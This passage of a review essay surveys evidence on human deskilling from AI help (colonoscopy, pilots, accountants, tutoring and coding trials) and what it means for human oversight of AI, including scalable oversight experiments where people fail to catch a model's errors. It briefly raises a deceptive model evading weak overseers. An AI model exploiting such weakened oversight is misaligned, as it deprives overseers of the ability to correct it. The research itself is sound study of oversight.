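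Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, the journal that had published their study printed several letters about it. In one, which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on the software may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the intestine. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the software fails. Their account would be more convincing if the doctors had found more adenomas with the software than they used to find without it. In a reply printed after this letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and a co-author were more cautious than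 they had been with GI & Hepatology News. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and said that better studies would have to determine whether the effect was real.

### Studies from Norway and Japan

The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory. The rates from the two countries therefore measure slightly different things.

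| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | Without AI, after using it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after the AI period than before it, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The Polish estimate, a 31 percent decline, falls outside that range but is itself uncertain. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better, as one would expect from chance alone.

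However, the software hadn't helped these six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it properly, and some found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to an assistant are unlikely to lose much skill from using it. The less experienced doctors found more with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results returned to their original level once it was gone. They had gained well over a year of experience in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

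Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A decline caused by the software might therefore disappear after its removal. The Norwegian figures would not show a short dip, because they average over the entire last period, in which most of the experienced doctors did 100 examinations or more.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation, because its doctors also had AI for some patients and not for others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years and 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve there. But ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden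 some harm, and the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included people who developed the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing boxes around tiny growths that hardly matter. Since patients weren't randomized to rooms, it is at least as likely that more of the seriously ill patients ended up in the rooms without AI. And if distraction is the cause, it affects doctors while the software is on, so it isn't a loss of skill.

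*Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians worse when they work without it, and found only the Polish study.

### Airline pilots without the navigation computer

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. The study of pilots that Macnamara and colleagues cite is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

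The pilots flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area with only the basic instruments, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed seven times, compared with four times on autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Seven of the 16 were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they had to abandon the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Almost all of them still knew how to operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were or decide what to do next.

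Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but many made little progress in working out what. When the altimeter was faulty, five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 drifted away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Deciding which reading to believe is closer to an overseer's work than steering is.

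The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who flew without automation. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in the old way of navigating and never practised it now, so a decline is likely, but its size is unknown. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment that tested pilots once they were proficient and again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated. This is good evidence that these skills decay when pilots stop flying completely, but airline pilots keep flying.

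### Accountants whose software went away

The third case comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*) were studying how automation affected the accountants' work there when they learned by accident that some of the staff were struggling with a task they used to do.

The accountants tracked how equipment and buildings lose value, which the firm's country treats differently for accounts and for tax. For seven years a program had done the calculations and produced finished tax reports. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they came to submit them with little or no checking. If the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. One of them said,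 "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself."

None of this caused trouble, because the program was right. The accountants told the researchers they hadn't worried about relying on it. Then the managers replaced it with a general accounting system, without realising how much the staff depended on the old one. The accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but that person disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

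This is the clearest example of people discovering they had lost a skill only when the machine was gone, but it is also the least well measured. The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, only some of whom had done this task, and nobody tested the accountants' skill. Two of those affected had joined the department at about the time the program arrived, so part of what looks like forgetting may be knowledge they never acquired. The work had also become harder because the new system lacked functions the old one had. The loss wasn't permanent, since the staff relearned the task by doing it. One said that checking the figures by hand was painstaking but made the whole process clearer.

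### Lost attention or lost skill

In all three professions, software took over the searching, tracking or calculating, and a person remained responsible for the result. Loss of attention explains the three cases to different degrees.

It explains the Polish result at least as well as loss of skill does. The doctors had decades of experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they can't have been short of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time were not to blame, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that AI changed those skills. They guess that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without the software.

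Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that make it plausible that doctors concentrate less, rather than lose skill. In one, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used detection software. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected help from AI. A study could separate the two explanations by showing doctors recorded examinations with known growths, before and after months of using the software, and paying them for accuracy. Doctors who had only stopped concentrating should do as well as before. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies didn't include such a test.

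Inattention in the moment is a weaker explanation for the pilots' mistakes. Casner and colleagues interrupted them about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the navigation computer and only 5 percent without it, yet they made serious errors without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer was navigating, and so missed the practice that monitoring the flight would have given them. With 16 pilots, some may also just have been less careful people. Inattention is an even less likely explanation for the accountants' trouble, since they were concentrating on the task and still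 didn't know how to do it.

Years of not paying attention may therefore lead to a real loss of skill, which would fit Bainbridge's fear about operators who only monitor. But none of the three studies shows that choosing among options causes this loss. The pilots and accountants mostly let the machine do the work, and the Polish study measured how well doctors find growths, not how well they tell a real growth from a false alarm once the AI has drawn a box around it. An overseer who has to compare several proposals and reject most of them is more actively involved than the accountants were.

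The Polish result also casts some doubt on the most popular remedy, regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for colonoscopy, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for overseers of AI agents. The Polish doctors already worked without the software on many days. If their decline was real, time without the AI wasn't enough to prevent it, and they may also have needed a reason to look as hard on those days as they had before the software arrived.

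## Experiments that give AI help in different ways and then remove it

The colonoscopy studies compared doctors before and after new software was introduced, so a change in the patients could be mistaken for a change in skill. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random to practise with or without AI. Everyone then takes the same test without it, and if enough people take part, any sizeable gap between the groups probably comes from how they practised.

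The immediate drop in people's scores when they lose the AI is less informative because it measures how much the tool was contributing, not whether they have lost any skill (Trattner 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*).

### Fractions with and without a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems online. About half of them could use a chatbot for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so a user who typed "answer?" got the answer immediately. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had lost the chatbot solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who never had it. They also skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for the other group. Wrong answers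 carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues count skipping as giving up.

This gap could come entirely from whom the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a requirement that people with a chatbot could meet by copying. In all, exclusions removed 26 percent of the comparison group but only 3 percent of the chatbot group. If the excluded people are counted as scoring zero on the last three problems, both groups average about 55 percent.

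Liu and colleagues saw the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers decided whom to exclude using only those problems and an attention check. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the chatbot. The gap shrank to 71 percent for the chatbot group against 77 percent for the comparison group, which is still unlikely to be chance, but the difference in skipping was no longer reliable. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Those who had lost the chatbot got 76 percent right, and the others got 89 percent.

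In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group, and those who had ignored the chatbot solved 89 percent. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these gaps may reflect differences between the people rather than the effects of answers or hints. Those who ignored it had practised in the same way as the comparison group and still scored 12 points higher, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, from the start.

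The comparison group may have done better because they had just warmed up on 11 problems, while many of the others had copied answers. That is more likely than people forgetting how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues also suggest that working alone feels slower and harder once people have received answers in seconds. Pay didn't depend on getting problems right, so people had little reason to persist, and a reward for accuracy might have closed part of the gap. The researchers tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

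In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 704 people in Britain for *Designing Against Deskilling*. The people who had practised fractions with an ordinary chatbot got 62 percent right when they worked alone, and those who had practised without one got 65 percent. This difference could easily be chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a six-point gap like the one in Liu's second experiment. The chatbot offered guidance first and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked, which fewer than 40 percent did. Maier and colleagues also told people in advance that they would take the test alone. Either detail could have led people to do more of the work themselves.

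### A programming library and two mathematics courses

Reviewing code, unlike adding fractions, is a large part of many overseers' work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the trial had 52 participants, mostly junior engineers who had used the Python language at least weekly for a year. They completed two coding tasks using the library, Trio, either with an AI assistant or by hand, and then took a quiz.

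The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. AI use impaired people's understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and the gap was widest for debugging. An overseer needs to be able to read and debug code to find flaws in an AI's program. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, also notes in its account that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

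These programmers were new to the library, so the trial shows reduced learning rather than the loss of a skill they already had. It compared coding with and without AI help, and nobody had to choose among several finished versions. Participants who handed the coding or debugging over to the AI scored far below those who stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking it about concepts. However, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on how elite skills form, points out that these subgroups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

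*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes the largest classroom trial, which had a similar result. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4. Those with the tutor earned practice grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Maier and colleagues add that the students didn't recognise that they had done worse. This supports the premise that people fail to notice when AI harms their performance, although here the harm was to learning.

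In a university course on mathematical proof, AI help had no measurable effect on exam results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students, picked at random, got an AI helper earlier than the other 78. While only the first group had it, their homework scores rose above the others', but they did no better on the next exam, which everyone took without AI. They averaged 70 percent and the others 71.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

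### When AI help improved later work

Practising with AI can also leave people better at working alone. Lira (2025) shows this in *Coach not crutch*, a set of studies in which people rewrote badly written cover letters. In the main experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on clear writing. Some then practised on a letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI and could earn a bonus for doing it well.

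Those who had practised with the tool wrote the best letters, even though they had typed much less and reported less effort. The average member of this group did better than about 65 percent of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. When Lira asked 150 other people to predict the outcome, nearly two thirds expected practising alone to teach more.

A later experiment with 2,003 people is closer to selection-based oversight. One group did not practise and only read an AI-written letter that they couldn't edit. They later wrote as well as people who had practised with the tool and better than people who had practised alone, despite spending about three minutes less on this stage. Lira concludes that participants learned from the AI's example, and cites research on worked examples in algebra. An overseer who reads good proposals all day might also learn from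 them.

Cover letters may be unusually easy to learn from, though, because the lesson recommended short sentences and helpful formatting, which a reader can see at a glance. Lira notes that the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem doesn't reveal how anyone arrived at it. Solo practice was also a weak comparison, since people who had done it wrote no better a day later than those who hadn't practised. An AI model produced the main scores by grading the letters on the lesson's principles, which the tool also followed. When people instead picked which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, AI practice had a smaller advantage over solo practice, with average ratings of 0.54 and 0.50.

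*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a gain that lasted longer. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. All the students then took a five-question test without any help. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or about a third of a question, than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were 3.9 points ahead on another test, and graders also preferred the essays they wrote then without AI.

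Both groups spent about the same total time on the task. Students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, and they most often asked the chatbot to explain concepts. Those who had the chatbot do the work for them submitted better essays in the first session but had no such advantage a week later. They made up 9 percent of the AI users, probably about seven students, so this comparison is weak evidence.

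The writers in Lira's experiment knew they would have to write without AI and would earn more for doing it well. Contractor and Reyes also told students they would have to demonstrate what they had learned and their performance would affect their pay. In Liu's experiments, participants lost the chatbot without warning and earned nothing extra for good answers. The trials differ in too many other ways to show that advance warning and pay explain the results, but an overseer who never expects to work unaided has more in common with Liu's participants.

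Experienced people may also learn more from the same help. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month trial in which 133 patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. The AI improved junior lawyers' drafts most while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but juniors on average gained nothing. Senior lawyers presumably know enough to see why one of the AI's phrases is better than their own. The result is more encouraging for organisations that put experts in charge of AI than for those that expect beginners to become experts by working with it.

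### Winning at Othello with help and losing without it

People who do well with an AI don't necessarily learn from it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied beginners at Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each of 111 people finished a partly played game while talking to an AI coach, then finished two similar games alone. The coach had access to the best move and would reveal it on request. Another 100 people played all three games without the coach. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they assigned people to the two groups at random.

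People who had the coach ended the first game with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people who played alone. In the two games without it, the groups ended with nearly the same number of discs. But people who had used the coach felt more successful in those games than the others did, which is another sign that they couldn't tell how much they had learned.

Among the people with a coach, those who scored higher with its help tended to score lower without it. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exactly reversed. One participant began by asking "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This person narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 in the other two. Another participant never asked for a move, but asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares were usually better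 than middle ones. That player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, and rated the coach as unhelpful.

In the wider data, too, people who often explained their own thinking to the coach did better alone, while people who often asked for the move did better with the coach and worse without it. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages beat the group without a coach by about 1.8 discs a game. Li and colleagues warn that explaining may be a sign that people were paying attention to the board, not a cause of learning. Their measures of people's prior skill at the game hardly predicted results, even for people who played alone.

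An employer who picked overseers by how well they work with an AI could end up with people who are especially poor without it. In human-plus-engine chess, a player's ordinary rating barely predicted how well they did with an engine. In this Othello study, players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, probably because they could win most quickly with a perfect coach if they stopped thinking about the game.

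### Trials that come closest to judging

Most of these experiments test whether people can produce an answer. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people could tell real news from fake, which is close to approving or rejecting a proposal. The 67 participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated by AI. They discussed each one with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged it again. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

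The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15 points lower in the fourth week than at the start of the study. The whole decline came from people mistaking fakes for real items. They recognised no more of the real items than before, so they hadn't just become readier to believe everything.

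For an overseer, this would mean approving more bad proposals, but the study can't show that the chatbot was responsible. Everyone used it, so there was no comparison group, as Trattner also notes. With so few items in each session, the later ones may just have been harder. People's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by only 7 points over the month, which could be chance. If their skill had eroded, the loss should have shown up there too. Rani and colleagues think tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the larger decline. There was no sign, however, that a month of being corrected taught people to spot fakes.

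Trattner mentions a more encouraging experiment on recommending exercises. People who saw explanations contrasting one option with another made better decisions on their own immediately afterwards than people who saw explanations arguing for a single option. This fits the idea that people learn from comparing alternatives, though the experiment didn't include a delayed test.

Research on creativity distinguishes divergent thinking from convergent thinking, the narrowing down to one answer, which is closer to an overseer's work. According to Maier and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that help from a language model lowered people's later unaided performance in both. If that result holds up, AI help can harm later performance even when the task is to narrow down possibilities. However, working out one's own answer isn't the same as ranking finished proposals.

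### Delaying, rationing and reflecting on the help

Several researchers have looked for ways to use AI without the harm. One approach, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend for overseers, is to have people attempt the task before they see the AI's answer. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested this with data-science students who practised writing hints, giving some of them AI help immediately and others only later. The comparison included only 55 students, 15 of them in the delayed-help group, and the researchers had dropped some students from the immediate-help group so that all groups started at a similar level. Lira cites separate evidence that people learn more from AI explanations of mathematics problems if they attempt the problems first.

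Another approach is to give help in small pieces and deduct points for each one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following five rules. During a 20-minute middle phase, 82 of them could request hints. Each hint revealed the position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of the point that a correct solution earned. People with the smaller deduction used twice as many hints on average. Their speed at placing objects correctly improved least between the first phase and the last, both of which were without AI. The evidence for these differences is weak, partly because 33 of the 82 people never requested a hint. The groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the one that had the smaller deduction took longer.

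The share of time people spent thinking before asking for a hint modestly predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they bought did not. This would suggest that the time an overseer spends thinking before looking at the AI's proposals matters more than how often they look. However, people chose how long to think, so the more diligent ones may have improved for other reasons.

Maier and colleagues tried two ways of changing what people asked a chatbot for without restricting the chatbot. After each fraction problem, one group received a short message describing how they had used the chatbot and what this meant for their own practice. Another group earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. A further group got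 both the messages and the points.

The table compares these designs with ordinary AI help and with no AI. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Design and measure | Ordinary AI help | AI help with the design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only after a delay (*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, score out of 10) | 4.75 | 5.67 | 5.70 |
| More expensive hints (Wu and colleagues, gain in correct objects per minute; "ordinary" means cheap hints) | 1.32 | 1.66 | 1.95 |
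| Messages about one's own reliance (Maier and colleagues, percent correct) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Points for asking for less (Maier and colleagues, percent correct) | 62 | 58 | 65 |

None of these designs clearly beat working without AI. The first three may have reduced the harm, or the shortfall in learning, that came with ordinary help. The last didn't help. Its points were meant to discourage only requests for full answers, but they made people consult the chatbot less often for any kind of help. The messages changed what people asked for. After requesting one full answer, people who got the messages requested another on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people who didn't.

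The evidence that the messages helped is also weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues pooled the two groups that received them (67 and 64 percent correct) and compared them with the two AI groups that didn't (62 and 58 percent), so some of the difference comes from the low scores of the group that got only points. The researchers had predicted an improvement and used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of harm. With an ordinary two-sided test, the result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

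In the high-school trial, a tutor designed to give hints instead of answers had a similar effect. It largely removed the loss on the exam but didn't raise grades above those of students without AI. In the chess-club trial, too, players learned less if they could call up the best move whenever they liked. But Riva and colleagues describe one teaching design that beat good instruction without AI. In a trial with 194 physics undergraduates, students learned more, and faster, from an AI tutor built to make them work actively than from a lively classroom lesson.

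The other clear gains came from Lira's writing tool and from the ordinary chatbots in Contractor and Reyes's trial, neither of which withheld anything. Protecting people's skills may therefore depend less on hiding the AI's answers than on whether people can learn from those answers and have a reason to try. People can see what makes a good cover letter work by reading it, but they can't see how to solve a fraction problem from the final number. Database designs probably fall in between, since a reader can see how the tables fit together but not which alternatives the designer rejected.

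### The comparison that is still missing

Riva and colleagues note that most of the evidence on individuals covers periods from minutes to weeks. Even the patent trial lasted only three months, much less than a career in oversight. Most participants were also beginners at the task or had no professional stake in it. These trials can show that AI help changes how much people learn or how hard they try, but they provide little evidence on whether an expert's judgment fades over years of reviewing an AI's work.

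None of these experiments compares people who choose among several complete AI proposals with people who write their own. In most of the trials, the AI offers one answer at a time, and the person accepts it, edits it or asks for something else. The task for Lira's readers was close to pure evaluation, but they saw only one letter, which was meant to be good. Nobody has tested whether they would have learned more from ranking five letters, some of them bad, or whether practice at ranking would have made them better at ranking new letters on their own.

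Trattner has proposed an experiment with four groups of people who check whether claims are true. In the first group, people see the AI's verdict first. In the second, the AI shows them the evidence, and they must commit to a judgment before they see its verdict. The third group practises without AI, and the fourth spends the same time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone judges new claims without AI. To study the effect of choosing among options, researchers could replace one of the AI groups with people who choose among several AI proposals.

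The group with the unrelated activity serves the same purpose as the resting group in the database experiment. Lira could tell that solo practice had taught people almost nothing only because some people had skipped practice. Liu's fraction experiments had no group that skipped practice, so they can't show whether using the chatbot left people worse off than doing nothing or whether they only missed the benefit of practising.

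## Whether oversight fails when the human's own judgment is weak

An overseer whose judgment has declined may still do the job well with the AI's help. People who care more about preserving the joint performance of human and AI than the person's own judgment expect this. Human-plus-engine chess supports them, since a player's ordinary rating barely predicted how well they played with an engine. But chess engines are almost always right and never deceptive, and oversight matters most when the AI is wrong. The chess results are therefore weak evidence that someone with poor judgment can still catch an AI's mistakes.

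### What a loss of judgment costs the pair

Psychologists measure how well someone can tell two things apart with a number called d′ ("d-prime"), or discriminability. Suppose an overseer compares two proposals and forms an impression of how good each one is. The impressions are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, but on average the better proposal makes the better impression by an amount d′. The gap between the two impressions then averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both impressions add noise to it. The overseer picks correctly whenever the gap favours the better proposal:

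P(right) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If d′ falls from 2 to 1, accuracy falls from about 92 to 76 percent, so the overseer makes about three times as many mistakes.

If an AI also recommends one of the two proposals and is right 90 percent of the time, the overseer does best by following the recommendation unless their own impression is strongly against it. The table assumes that the overseer knows how reliable they and the AI each are, and that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

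| | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone, right (%) | 92 | 76 |
| AI alone, right (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Overseer and AI together, right (%) | 96 | 91 |
| AI's mistakes that the overseer corrects (%) | 74 | 20 |

The overseer now corrects a fifth of the AI's mistakes instead of three quarters, and adds almost nothing to the accuracy the AI would reach alone. A manager who tracked only the pair's accuracy might not worry, because it would fall by only five points. These figures assume the overseer knows their judgment has declined. An overseer who didn't know, and kept overruling the AI as readily as before, would lower the pair's accuracy to about 88.5 percent, which is worse than the AI alone.

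### Knowledge that the model lacked

Scalable oversight is research on how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. In an influential early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can get good answers from a model they can't fully trust.

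Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked at the conversations behind that result. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If clever questioning had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't.

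A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without evaluating the model's answers. Suppose the person knows 20 of 100 answers, and the model gets 14 of those 20 right and 56 of the other 80. The model alone scores 70, but the pair scores 76. If a later model gets 90 right, including all 20 that the person knows, the person adds nothing to the score.

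The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. The explanation also doesn't account for all of the earlier result, because Bowman's team used reading-comprehension questions too, and on those, conversation length was unrelated to success.

### Checking an AI that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions most people would know little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose between two possible answers to each question, discussed it with the chatbot GPT-3.5, and answered again. The chatbot had got exactly three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly.

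People were right 55 percent of the time before talking with the chatbot and 71 percent afterwards. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted its direct answers. They had little judgment of their own, so they gained a lot from the AI, but they lost some of that gain by overruling it when it was right.

People did sometimes catch the chatbot's mistakes. In 72 conversations, they chose the right answer even though the chatbot's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot ended up giving the right answer during the conversation. But in 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. So a person can find some errors without knowing the subject. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably fail against a consistently wrong or competently deceptive model.

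Half of the participants had first read an argument for each of the two answers. This group was more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The group's overall accuracy was not reliably better. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, opposing arguments made no difference.

The second experiment gave people a better chance. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and its explanation, and could then search the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Those with the list got 73 percent right, and those without it got 74 percent.

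Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73 percent. Two of them, with 90 and 88 percent, did better than all 106 people who had the AI's answer, while two others got only 50 and 58 percent. Scores in the groups with AI clustered much more tightly around the AI's own accuracy. Seeing its answer may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered those of strong ones. But Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the group without AI, and with only ten people, the true average for such a group could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s.

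If that average is about right, weak judgment wasn't the main problem in this experiment. People could evidently match the AI through their own research, yet those who combined their research with the AI's answer did no better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. After searching the web, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened among 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation.

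Recchia, Mangat and colleagues caution in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the AAAI version of their paper, that their results offer little evidence about scalable oversight beyond the simple methods they tried. The models they used are also old. Newer models know far more, so there are fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

### How much people add to a stronger AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how much people could still add to a more recent model, GPT-5-mini. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model got 68.9 percent right, and a majority vote among members of the public got 49.9 percent. The researchers combined the two with rules that used the human answer when the model's confidence was low. The best rule got 69.3 percent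 right.

People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a rule that always followed whichever of them was right would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rule gained only 0.4 points, less than a twentieth of what was possible, and the study was far too small to show that this gain was more than chance. The gain was small partly because the model's confidence poorly predicted when it was wrong, and did not predict it at all on the questions about deception.

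One part of the study resembles selection-based oversight. People saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, each answer with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. But they improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second instead of comparing the two, even when the second was correct.

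*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a similar result in a larger data set of 35,613 judgments by 416 people. With AI assistance, participants corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. In those cases, an organisation that judged its overseers by overall accuracy would have seen only an improvement.

Earlier research suggests that how well a human-AI pair performs depends on which of the two is better at the task. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which covered 106 experiments. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 below the AI. Most of these experiments used simple classification programs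 that predate today's language models, and their results varied greatly.

People can still add something to a capable model on some tasks. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made inventory decisions with advice from a language model and a standard planning formula. They scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with only the formula or the language model with only the formula.

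The participants in the GPT-5-mini study were not experts, and experts might have added more. Still, on one set of 60 questions about hidden deception, the participants got one more right than the model did. They tended to notice attempts to manipulate someone, while the model tended to notice technical threats. If human judgment declined in an area like this, the AI couldn't make up for the loss.

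### Overseers who share the AI's errors

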